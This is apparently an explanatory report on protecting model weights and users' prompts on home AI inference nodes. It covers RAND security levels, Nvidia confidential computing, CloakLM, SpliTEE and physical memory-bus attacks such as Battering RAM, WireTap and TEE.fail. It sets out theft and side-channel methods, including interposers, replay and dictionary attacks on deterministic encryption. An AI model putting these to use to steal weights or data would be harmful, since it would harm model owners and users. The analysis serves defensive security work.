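A node would normally keep the weights in a file on its disk so that it can restart without downloading them again. When the service starts, the node reads the file into main memory and sends the weights to the GPUs' memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that the weights stay there unchanged while the service runs. Common serving software puts the weights in long unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Someone with a raw copy of the GPU memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and the shape of its tables.

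A disk keeps its contents without power, so a thief who takes an unencrypted one gets the whole model. Encryption prevents this if the key is not stored in the same cabinet. The fleet manager could send the key each time the node starts, and stop sending it if the node is stolen. Main memory and GPU memory lose their contents soon after the power goes off, so GPUs that a burglar removes and sells no longer contain the model.

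A running node is more exposed because it holds the weights in memory. XFRA's backup battery would keep the node running even if an intruder cut the power to the house. On a GPU marketplace, the host could use administrator rights to copy the weights as they load, unless confidential computing protects them. An attacker who has opened the box can also try to tap the connections between the chips.

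### Which models fit in one cabinet

The storage a model needs is easy to calculate:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often store weights at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but usually makes the model somewhat worse. A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits.

An RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has 96 gigabytes of memory. The 16 in an XFRA node have 1,536 gigabytes in total, or 768 in each of the node's two compute modules.

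| Number of weights | Size at 16 bits | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits | GPUs needed to hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 1 |
| 400 billion | 800 GB | 400 GB | 200 GB | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 6 |
| 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 3,000 GB | 1,500 GB | 16, with almost no room left for users' requests |

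A trillion-weight model at 8 bits would take up about two thirds of the node's GPU memory. A model that size is much larger than the "modest-size" model Mahadev Satyanarayanan had in mind. It may still run slowly even though it fits, especially if it must exchange data between the two modules, but speed hardly matters to an intruder copying the weights, as long as the whole model is in one cabinet.

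An intruder can take the disk in minutes. Copying 1 terabyte over the internet takes about 56 hours at an upload speed of 40 megabits per second, or a little over two hours on a gigabit fiber line. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, advises developers to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight, because a model reduced this way still works decently. Copying only 4 bits would halve both upload times.

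An operator can greatly slow theft over the network by capping outgoing traffic, though this would not prevent someone from stealing the disk itself. The cap can be low because answering requests produces little outgoing data. Suppose a busy node writes 10,000 tokens a second at about 4 bytes each, or 40 kilobytes a second. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief would need about 290 days to send out 1 terabyte, even using the whole allowance.

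### Public, adapted and closed models

If the developer has published the weights, an intruder learns no secrets by copying them, because anyone can download them. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of such a model.

A company may take a public model and fine-tune it on its own contracts, source code or customer records. It can store the result as a complete model or as a small file of adjustments, called an adapter. In a common design, the adapter represents changes to a d × d table of weights as two tables of d × r numbers each. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, that is 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4%. For a model with 70 billion weights, the adapter would take up roughly half a gigabyte at 16 bits. If the company uses an adapter, a thief needs to copy only that file, because he can download the public model legally. Sending it out would take about four hours even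 under the traffic cap above.

A competitor might gain little from copying the company's fine-tuning, because fine-tuning usually costs little compared with training the original model. The data behind it may be worth more. Models can memorize sensitive text from their training and repeat it, as Batan Arachchige and colleagues note, and a thief with a copy of the model can query it for such text for as long as he likes.

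The most valuable models to steal are closed frontier models, the most capable ones whose developers keep the weights secret. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that cost but still needs computing power to run the model and a description of its structure, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits, which matters most if the model can help someone do serious harm.

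RAND counts at least one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak involved a burglary. Both cases suggest that the risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people hold a copy, and a fleet of 8,000 houses would add thousands of such people.

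SPAN has not publicly named any model that runs on its nodes, though Chris Lander told Scientific American that the network can support most inference for chat, business use, coding and AI agents. The nodes seem most likely to run public models and adapted versions of them. According to Batan Arachchige and colleagues, the companies with the best models don't let users run them on their own devices, because they want to protect the weights. Those companies would presumably be just as reluctant to put their models in a node on the side of someone's house.

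### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system at that level can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND did not assess home nodes, so the last column of the table is an inference from RAND's requirements.

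| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical requirements | Could an unguarded house meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Most copies are in ordinary cloud data centers, which have guards | Yes, for a minority of the copies |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Every data center has guards and admits only authorized people; visits are restricted and logged | No |
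| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space; frequent sweeps for intruders and planted devices | No |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | More guards, a log of all access and a ban on devices near the machines | No |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections and, for storage, a completely isolated network | No |

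A house could be part of an SL1 system only because RAND requires the weights to be in data centers "primarily (but not necessarily exclusively)", which allows a few copies elsewhere.

At SL3, RAND wants the weights kept in a small number of centrally managed places, on machines that the developer doesn't share with other organizations, and out of reach of any third-party service. SPAN plans thousands of sites with several tenants per node, and would itself be a third-party service, so even a guard at every house would not be enough to meet SL3.

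RAND calls its levels benchmarks, not a compliance standard, and accepts that an organization may reach the same goal by other means. An operator could therefore object that this takes the levels too literally, since a cabinet that erases its keys when someone opens it might partly replace a guard. The objection is fair for a burglar with a crowbar but weaker for a skilled attacker, because RAND lists defeating a device's hardware protections as a separate kind of physical attack and warns that strong defenses elsewhere do not make up for a gap in physical security.

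The levels apply only to weights that someone has a reason to keep secret, so none of this is a reason to keep public models out of homes.

### Newer standards and developers' own rules

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic and proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for inference that use proven technology. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, which is nearly the opposite of a home node. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five similar levels for a developer's technical know-how. This could matter for home nodes too, because someone who copies the serving software along with the weights may learn how the developer makes its models run efficiently.

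The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, is turning the top level into a detailed standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), requires each group of machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights to stay within one building. Visitors must enter through double doors, one of which stays locked while the other is open, and two authorized people must always be present. Response to an alarm must come within 5 minutes, or 15 if the material is in approved locked containers.

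Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a laboratory that has almost automated its own AI research, so it would be unreasonable to fault a house for failing to meet their standard. But they also observe that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, so an operator who puts those chips in a side yard has no assurance from the makers that the chips will withstand such attacks.

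For less extreme cases, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) refers developers who keep their weights private to existing US government standards, such as the general Cybersecurity Framework or a stricter set of controls for high-impact systems.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced public criticism over weights on other companies' machines. In May 2025, it began to apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with the release of Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists the measures it had planned, which included requiring several people to approve access to weights, using fake weights as bait for intruders, and regularly sweeping its premises. The company also had to document how models in a partner's environment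 would meet the standard.

The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that a developer's weights are no safer than the company that hosts them, and that Anthropic was probably not protected against corporate spies at its cloud providers. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that a policy change on 14 May 2025 had resolved the issue. The change removed "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 protections had to stop. The critic took that term to include executives at the cloud providers.

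By the same logic, a household with a node would be more like a cloud provider's cleaner than its chief executive, because it has physical access to the machine but no authority over the weights. An exclusion for sophisticated insiders would therefore not obviously cover the household.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 around published safety goals and reports on the risks of all its deployed models. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, covers the safety levels only in an appendix of notes. If Anthropic put a model on home nodes, its risk report would presumably have to cover them. No frontier developer, including Anthropic, is publicly known to plan this.

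### Splitting a model across several houses

An operator could avoid keeping a whole model in any one house. One node could hold the first few layers, a second node the next few, and so on. Each node would run its layers and send the intermediate results to the next node.

If eight houses each hold an equal share of a 1-terabyte model, a burglar who copies one share gets 125 gigabytes of layers that can't produce answers on their own. RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be useful to a thief, but warns that 25% of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous. That warning may not apply exactly, because a slice of layers differs from a selection of experts, but it suggests that two or three large slices would be too few to protect the model.

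Hosts who pool their slices can put the whole model back together, and they don't have to break any encryption to do it. Suppose 8,000 nodes run a model in eight slices, so that 1,000 nodes hold each slice. A thief who knows which node holds what needs to rob only eight. If he picks nodes at random, he needs on average

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22 nodes

to get every slice. That is much better than losing the model at the first house, but a single street of new homes might have 22 nodes. The operator could put the slices in different cities. On a GPU marketplace this would help less, because one person can offer eight machines under eight names and wait for the pieces to arrive.

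Splitting also slows the model down. Each new token has to pass through all eight houses in order before the model can start on the next. If each trip between houses takes 20 milliseconds, the full circuit takes 160 milliseconds, so a user gets at most six tokens a second, before counting calculation time. The fleet can work on many users' requests at once, so splitting reduces its total output less than it slows each user's response.

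Long documents are a bigger problem. A 10,000-token document produces about 164 megabytes of intermediate data, at 8,192 numbers per token and two bytes per number. Sending that from one house to the next takes 33 seconds at 40 megabits per second, or 1.3 seconds on a gigabit line.

Splitting a model across houses may also worsen customers' privacy. Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct users' prompts from the intermediate numbers and reached almost 80% accuracy. They tested small models, with 3 to 4 billion weights, split between two processors in one machine. The figure may differ for a large model split across several houses, but the hosts would receive the same kind of data. Splitting a model eight ways could therefore protect the weights from each host while giving eight hosts, instead of one, a chance to read the prompts. Adding random noise to the numbers can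 hide the text, but it corrupts the answers unless a trusted processor removes it.

### Prompts, documents and answers

A customer's data is private even when the model is public. Batan Arachchige and colleagues list sexual orientation, mental health, program code and client information among the things prompts can reveal. Businesses also attach whole documents, and the model's answer often repeats the important parts.

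What an intruder gets depends on how long he has access. A prompt normally stays in memory only while the node is working on it or keeping the conversation open, so someone who steals a switched-off node gets no prompts unless the software has saved them to disk. Fine-tuning data would probably stay on the disk for the whole job. A host who can read the memory of a running node could collect prompts for months.

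Text is also much easier to smuggle out than weights. A 1,000-word prompt takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on a cheap 8-gigabyte memory stick. For one type of SL3 server, RAND suggests limiting output to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, leaking a trillion-weight model would take more than a century, even with each weight stored in 4 bits, but an intruder could still extract 66 such prompts an hour.

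Home nodes may expose people's data to their neighbors, a problem that a distant data center doesn't have. Scientific American reports that nearby nodes would suit voice assistants, live translation and other tasks that need a quick reply. If the fleet manager sends such requests to the closest node, the host may live near the people who made them. A neighbor might recognize the voice of someone asking a medical question, and have more reason to care about it than a data center technician would.

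A closed model's answers have some value because a competitor can use them to train an imitation. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect. A host would have only a small advantage over paying customers, who can also collect answers. The host would get them for free, along with other customers' questions.

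## How can a model run on a machine whose keeper is not trusted?

Confidential computing keeps a node's unencrypted weights and prompts inside a protected area of its processors called a trusted execution environment (TEE). A model's owner can send an encrypted copy of the model to a stranger's machine and withhold the key until the chips supply proof that they are genuine and that the protection is on.

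Suppose the owner of a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights wants to run it on one GPU of an XFRA node. Suppose too that the host is dishonest and has the administrator rights that a marketplace host normally has. SPAN has not said that it uses confidential computing, so the example is based on what the hardware allows.

### From the owner's server to a protected virtual machine

The owner encrypts the 70-gigabyte file before it leaves the server and keeps the key. The node downloads the file to its disk, where a copy is useless without the key. But the node has to decrypt the file to run the model, and on an ordinary computer the key would be in main memory, where an administrator could find it.

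Secure boot controls which software starts on the machine. The motherboard stores certificates from approved software makers, and its firmware checks the signature on the first program before running it (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). That program loads the core of the operating system, which also needs a valid signature. Startup halts if either signature is missing or wrong. This makes it hard for a burglar to replace the operating system unnoticed, but a marketplace host owns the motherboard and can usually turn the check off. Even on a correctly signed system, the administrator can read the memory.

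The processor's TEE keeps the administrator out of a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. Normally the software that runs a virtual machine can read everything in it. A confidential virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key, which the processor uses to encrypt whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory. AMD calls this technology SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX. Nvidia's GPU protection requires a processor that supports confidential virtual machines. SPAN's XFRA node has AMD EPYC processors. Recent EPYC models have SEV-SNP, but SPAN hasn't said which model the node uses.

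The virtual machine is running but holds no secrets yet. The host supplied the software it started with and may have altered it, so the owner still has no reason to send the key.

### The encrypted link to the GPU

The processor and the GPU exchange data over PCIe, a connection that runs across the circuit board. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes that rebuilt a neural network without any loss, using only traffic recorded from an unprotected PCIe connection.

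A confidential virtual machine encrypts the data it sends to the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine puts the encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it internally. The host can also read the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. If the host resends an old message, the GPU rejects it because both sides count messages and the count no longer matches.

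A newer method encrypts the PCIe connection itself and lets the GPU use the private memory directly. It needs support from the processor, the GPU and any switch between them, and was not yet in general use when *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examined Nvidia's system. The paper reports that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still relied on bounce buffers, and that Linux gained its first support for the newer method in February 2026.

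### How the GPU enters its protected mode

Gu's team at IBM Research and Ohio State University worked out much of the design by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100 GPU and comparing the results with patents and open-source driver code. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP, as an XFRA node might.

An H100 contains several small control processors besides the ones that do the AI arithmetic. They start in a fixed order:

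1. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Permanent code inside the GPU checks its firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it as well.
2. This processor checks Nvidia's signature on the software for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU, and then starts it.
3. The GPU System Processor and the driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys, with separate ones for different kinds of traffic and for each direction.
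4. A third processor, SEC2, decrypts incoming data and checks that nobody has changed the commands. It also appears to switch on the protected mode.

With protection on, the GPU blocks the host from most of the GPU's controls and from the protected region, which is nearly all of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 16 megabytes of the GPU's control addresses from the host. With protection on, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero. The hardware also stops a program that has used the protected region from accessing memory outside it, so the program can't simply copy the weights to where the host could read them.

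### What outsiders could not verify

Nvidia has not published the full design. In the scan, 1,042 control addresses still returned values, and nobody outside Nvidia knows what most of them do. An Nvidia talk and the company's patents also differ on which control processor signs the GPU's attestation reports. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors are inside the protected boundary.

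The researchers found six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the contents were encrypted but the sequence numbers and queue positions were not, so a host could watch them and perhaps make the GPU repeat or skip a command. On another route, the time a transfer took revealed something about its size. None of these weaknesses exposed weights or prompts, and the researchers reported them to Nvidia.

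The researchers were least able to examine the route that carries the weights and prompts, because it runs through closed parts of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs. They saw CUDA fetch the right keys and call standard encryption functions, but couldn't follow the data from end to end, and they call their account of this step "reasoned speculation". This isn't evidence of a flaw, and Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to encrypt the route properly, but a model's owner has to take the company's word for the part that matters most. The driver code also suggests that Nvidia changed the startup order in the Blackwell generation, so the H100 findings may not all hold for the GPUs in a home node.

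### Attestation and the release of the key

Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines this key with fingerprints of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one byte of the file. The H100's report has 64 records, each containing a fingerprint of a component such as the firmware or its settings.

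To verify the report, the program first follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's own and checks with Nvidia that it hasn't revoked any of them. It then compares the fingerprints with reference values that Nvidia publishes, and the GPU fails verification if any of them doesn't match.

This program can run inside the virtual machine, but then the owner also has to know that the host hasn't tampered with the virtual machine. To help show this, the AMD processor signs its own report, which includes a fingerprint of the software the virtual machine started with. Nvidia runs an online service that checks the processor's and the GPU's evidence together, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

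The owner's key server must also guard against two simple tricks. A host could replay an old report from before he altered the machine, so the server sends a fresh random number that must appear in the new report. He could also forward a genuine report and collect the model's key himself. In a common design, the virtual machine prevents this by generating a key pair, keeping the private key secret, and putting a hash of the public key in the signed report. The server encrypts the model's key with that public key, so only the virtual machine can decrypt it.

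The server should rely on the signed reports and ignore the GPU's "ready" signal. The driver normally refuses work until somebody sets this signal after a successful check. But in a developer mode the signal is on from the start, according to the release notes for Nvidia's confidential computing software (Nvidia, 2025). A GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a server that requires a valid report will detect it.

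Once the checks succeed, the virtual machine receives the key and decrypts the weights. It encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them and loads them into its memory. A user's prompt arrives over an encrypted internet connection that ends inside the virtual machine, and the answer returns over the same connection.

| Stage | Who can read the weights or the prompt | What the dishonest host sees |
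|---|---|---|
| The owner encrypts the file | The owner | Nothing |
| The file is on the node's disk | The owner | The file's size and its encrypted contents |
| The virtual machine and GPU start | The owner | The starting software and the attestation reports |
| The key arrives | The owner, and now the software in the virtual machine | Encrypted traffic from the key server |
| The weights load | The owner, the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU | The amount and timing of encrypted traffic |
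| The first prompt and answer pass through | The user, the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU | When the request came, and roughly how long the prompt and answer were |

The software in the virtual machine can read everything once the key arrives. Attestation identifies that software but doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. If SPAN supplied a program that sent prompts back to SPAN, the attestation would confirm that this program was running. A tenant therefore has to inspect the software or trust someone who has. The tenant also needs the encrypted connection to end on the node, because if SPAN's fleet manager decrypted requests at a central gateway, SPAN could read them there.

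Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a machine stays available, so the host can still unplug it. Gu and colleagues also exclude attacks that open the chip package from those the H100's protection is meant to stop.

### What the GPU in a home node supports

SPAN's node reportedly contains RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs in Dell servers, which suggests they are the Server Edition. Nvidia's April 2025 data sheet for the Server Edition lists confidential computing as supported (Nvidia, 2025), as does *Where AI and Graphics Converge* on Nvidia's blog. The software followed in August 2025, when Nvidia's release notes first listed the card as supported.

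The notes limit each confidential virtual machine to one GPU. Nvidia called the limit temporary, but its *Supported Platforms* page still lists the RTX PRO 6000 as single-GPU and the more expensive B200 as usable alone or in groups. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 of the same reference design add support for grouping GPUs on the HGX B300, a server platform with up to eight of Nvidia's top GPUs, but mention no such change for the RTX PRO 6000.

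Super Protocol's guide to confidential computing hardware (2026) lists the RTX PRO 6000 among Blackwell products with more flexible multi-GPU options. But the combinations it describes are for systems with NVLink, a fast direct connection between GPUs, and Nvidia mentions encrypted NVLink only for the HGX B200 and B300. The single-GPU limit therefore probably still applied to home nodes in October 2026, though a software update could lift it.

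The 70-gigabyte model in the example fits on one card, with 26 gigabytes left for users' requests, but a trillion-weight model needs at least six cards. An XFRA node could therefore hold a very large model but not run it in the supported protected mode. The operator could split the model among several virtual machines that exchange encrypted results through the main processors, but this would require custom software and slow the model down. Protected nodes are better suited to running 16 separate copies of a smaller model.

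### Why separate memory chips need encryption

An H100's memory is in the same sealed package as its processor. To tap the wires between them, an attacker would have to open the package, which would probably destroy the chip, according to Gu and colleagues. Jain and colleagues report that the H100's protected mode controls who may read the weights in this memory but does not encrypt them.

The RTX PRO 6000 uses a cheaper type of memory, GDDR7, in separate chips soldered to the board around the processor. The wires connecting the chips to the processor run across the board, where someone who has opened the cabinet could try to reach them. According to Nvidia's release notes, the card encrypts its traffic with these chips when in protected mode. Presumably, then, the chips store only encrypted data, and someone who removed one could not read it.

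The $10,000 card seems better protected in this one respect than the H100, which costs three or four times as much. The notes don't explain how the encryption works, or whether the GPU would detect it if someone changed the stored data or replaced it with an old copy. Encryption alone hides data but doesn't prevent either kind of tampering.

Nvidia also reports in its notes that, as of August 2025, Blackwell GPUs in protected mode could not replace their encryption keys while running. This matters for machines meant to run unattended for months, because the more data a system encrypts under one key, the more material an eavesdropper has to work with. An operator would presumably have to restart the virtual machine from time to time, as Nvidia advises for another mode with the same problem.

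### What the protection costs in speed

Nvidia's headline figure for a protected system is 98% of normal speed. The company tested Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights stored at 8 bits, on the HGX B300. It used prompts of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, with between 4 and 256 requests running at once. Protection reduced output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. Only two of the 14 combinations of prompt length and request count reached 98%.

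The slowdown comes partly from the extra work of handing each task to the GPU securely, and partly from the slower encrypted link. The weights cross that link only once, at startup, and later traffic is mostly prompts and answers, which are small. A GPU that does a lot of work per task loses proportionally less time, so large models tend to slow down less than small ones. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. These figures are second-hand and should count for less than Nvidia's own test, but they fit the same explanation.

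Jain and colleagues cite earlier research that found a longer delay, roughly 10 to 20%. Better software may explain some of the gap. Nvidia's test used serving programs modified for protected mode, so an operator using older versions might not get the same speed.

Nvidia did not run this test on the RTX PRO 6000, which has the additional job of encrypting its memory traffic. A rough calculation shows why that could matter. The card's data sheet gives a memory speed of 1,597 gigabytes per second. To write one token for a single user, the GPU has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights in the example, so it can produce at most

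1,597 ÷ 70 ≈ 23 tokens per second

If encryption slowed the memory by 5%, this limit would fall by about one token per second. When the GPU serves many users at once, it reads the weights once for all of them, so memory speed matters less.

If protection cut a home node's performance by about 4%, as in Nvidia's test, and the node earned the $88,000 a year guessed earlier, protection would cost about $3,500 a year. That is a little more than the expected loss from a 2% yearly theft rate. The real cost could be lower, because the guess assumes that half the node's hours go unsold anyway. An operator with valuable models or private data on its nodes would find it hard to justify going without this protection to save money.

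### Alternatives to a protected GPU

Many machines can't use Nvidia's protected mode. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page advertises it for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, but Nvidia's list of supported GPUs contains no gaming cards. SEV-SNP and TDX are also features of server processors. A marketplace that rents out gaming PCs would therefore need another method, or would have to send those PCs only work that doesn't need to be secret.

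CloakLM, a system by Jain and colleagues, makes a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to use. It splits the weights into pieces and scatters them in shuffled order across the memory, while the serving software keeps a private map of where each piece is. It also limits spare traffic on the link to the GPU, so an intruder can't copy the weights out quickly. It needs no special hardware and reportedly runs LLaMA and Qwen models at nearly normal speed.

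CloakLM assumes that nobody has tampered with the operating system and drivers. That might suit an XFRA node, where the operator controls the software and the household has only physical access. A marketplace host controls the software too, and could read the map and undo the shuffling. Jain and colleagues describe the goal as making attacks harder, and don't promise secrecy. The scattered pieces are still unencrypted, so a thief might be able to reassemble a fine-tuned version of a public model by matching them to the original, which would differ only slightly.

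SpliTEE, from Batan Arachchige and colleagues, protects prompts with a TEE on the main processor and an ordinary GPU. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying a table of weights, W, by numbers derived from the prompt, x. The TEE adds random noise, r, before it sends those numbers to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the disguised numbers, and the TEE subtracts the effect of the noise, which it can partly calculate in advance:

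W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

The GPU never receives x itself, but the result is correct apart from small rounding errors. These errors grow with the amount of noise, so the designers calculated how much noise they could add without harming the model's answers. An earlier system, Slalom, used the same method but had to round the model's numbers first, which reduced accuracy.

In tests on models with 3 and 4 billion weights, SpliTEE ran up to 43% faster than a version of Slalom adapted to language models, and nearly twice as fast as the same model run entirely inside an Intel TEE. That is still slow, because the Intel TEE works without a GPU. An attacker who tried to rebuild the prompts did little better than someone guessing common words. The GPU gets the weights undisguised, however, so SpliTEE suits a public model with private prompts. It also assumes that the host may try to read the prompts but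 will follow the procedure, and a cheating marketplace host might not follow it.

Other split systems try to hide the weights too. SOTER multiplies them by a secret number before passing them to the GPU, and the TEE later reverses the effect. If the same number multiplies a whole table of weights, the ratios between them stay visible, so this seems weak protection for a valuable model. TwinShield aims to hide both weights and prompts, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that part of its method for disguising data has no security proof and may be open to algebraic attacks.

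Computation on encrypted data removes the need to trust a chip maker. With homomorphic encryption, the node does arithmetic on ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt. With secure multiparty computation, several machines each hold a random-looking share of the data and work out the answer together, which keeps the data secret as long as they don't pool their shares. Multiplying by known weights is fairly easy in this scheme, because each machine can multiply its own share. Other steps in a language model require the machines to exchange messages in every layer, which would be very slow over home internet connections.

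| Method | What it hides from the host | What stays exposed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's protected mode | Weights, prompts and answers | Traffic volume and timing, and some details of commands | 1.0% to 7.5% of output, for a 397-billion-weight model on an HGX B300 |
| CloakLM | The arrangement of the weights, from someone who copies raw GPU memory | Everything, if the host controls the operating system | Close to none, for LLaMA and Qwen models |
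| SpliTEE | Prompts | Weights | Nearly twice as fast as a TEE without a GPU, for models with 3 and 4 billion weights |
| Encrypted computation | Prompts and, in some designs, weights | Mainly the size and timing of requests | Heavy computation or network traffic, and changes to the model |

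## Do these protections hold against someone who can open the box?

Intel and AMD do not promise that their trusted execution environments (TEEs) will withstand physical attacks, because they assume the machine is in a guarded building. Thiergart and colleagues report that makers of commercial AI chips in general also exclude physical attacks from what their protections have to stop. Nvidia's documents are less explicit, but its protected mode depends on an Intel or AMD processor and so has the same gap.

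A house does not meet that assumption. Three studies published in 2025 showed that tampering can defeat the protection, using equipment that cost between 50 euros and $1,000. The attack that works on the newest servers also requires control of the machine's operating system. A host on a GPU marketplace has that control, but a household with an XFRA node on its wall does not.

### What memory encryption can stop

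Processor makers defend against a thief who pulls out the memory modules and reads them elsewhere by encrypting all the data stored in them. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), processor makers do not defend against someone who attaches a device to the wires of a running machine. In all three studies, the device was an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and observes or alters the traffic.

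For several years, the price of the equipment needed for a physical attack was itself a defense. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone listening on the memory wires could see which addresses a protected program used, even though the data was encrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Companies that ran TEEs on strangers' machines could argue that nobody outside a well-funded laboratory would try such an attack.

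Chuang's team then did it with secondhand equipment for under $1,000, a tenth of the price of one GPU in an XFRA node. The team considers the method within reach of hobbyists.

### How encrypted data can give itself away

All three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, exploit deterministic encryption. A server processor encrypts each block of memory with a function of three inputs:

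ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The encryption uses the memory address so that the same data looks different in different places. But the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. Battering RAM relies on this to pass off old encrypted data as current. WireTap and TEE.fail use the repetition to work out hidden data from the encrypted traffic.

Suppose a protected program answers medical questions and always writes its answer, "yes" or "no", to memory address 500. The codes below are made up, and real ciphertext blocks are longer.

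| Moment | Answer at address 500 | Ciphertext on the wires | What the eavesdropper knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| He asks a question whose answer is yes | yes | 7F2A | 7F2A means yes |
| He asks a question whose answer is no | no | C913 | C913 means no |
| A stranger asks a question | yes | 7F2A | The stranger's answer is yes |

The eavesdropper builds a dictionary of possible values without ever learning the key, so the attack works only if there are few values to list. Model weights are a poor target because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights and therefore has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list.

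Cryptographic keys are random, but software often processes them a few bits at a time. If a program handles a 256-bit key in pieces of 4 bits, each piece has only 16 possible values. An eavesdropper can then work out the 64 pieces separately instead of guessing the whole key at once, which would be infeasible. With the key, the eavesdropper can decrypt whatever it protects, which may include the model's weights.

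Adding a number that changes with every write would fix this, because "yes" would then look different each time. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers did this. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped the feature for servers while raising the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The changing numbers, or counters, take up space and time. If every 64-byte block needed an 8-byte counter, the 3 terabytes of memory in an XFRA node would need 375 gigabytes of counters, and the processor would have to protect those from tampering as well.

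### The three attacks

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, alters memory traffic instead of just reading it. Each memory address normally leads to its own place in memory. The interposer makes a protected address and one the attacker controls lead to the same place. The processor still blocks him from the protected address, but he can reach the same data through the other one. He can also save an encrypted block and put it back later, which is called replay (The Hacker News, 2025). The processor decrypts the old block as usual because the key and address haven't changed.

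The same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM evades the startup check for doubled addresses because the interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and misdirects addresses only afterwards. According to KU Leuven, the interposer costs less than 50 euros and lets someone with limited access to the motherboard carry out the attack without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers published everything needed to build one.

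WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, intercepts data travelling to and from DDR4, an older type of server memory. It targets Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, whereas the newer TDX protects whole virtual machines. The researchers extracted an attestation key, the secret a machine uses to sign its attestation reports. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the extraction time at under 45 minutes. The team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and received the seed that protects the network's secrets.

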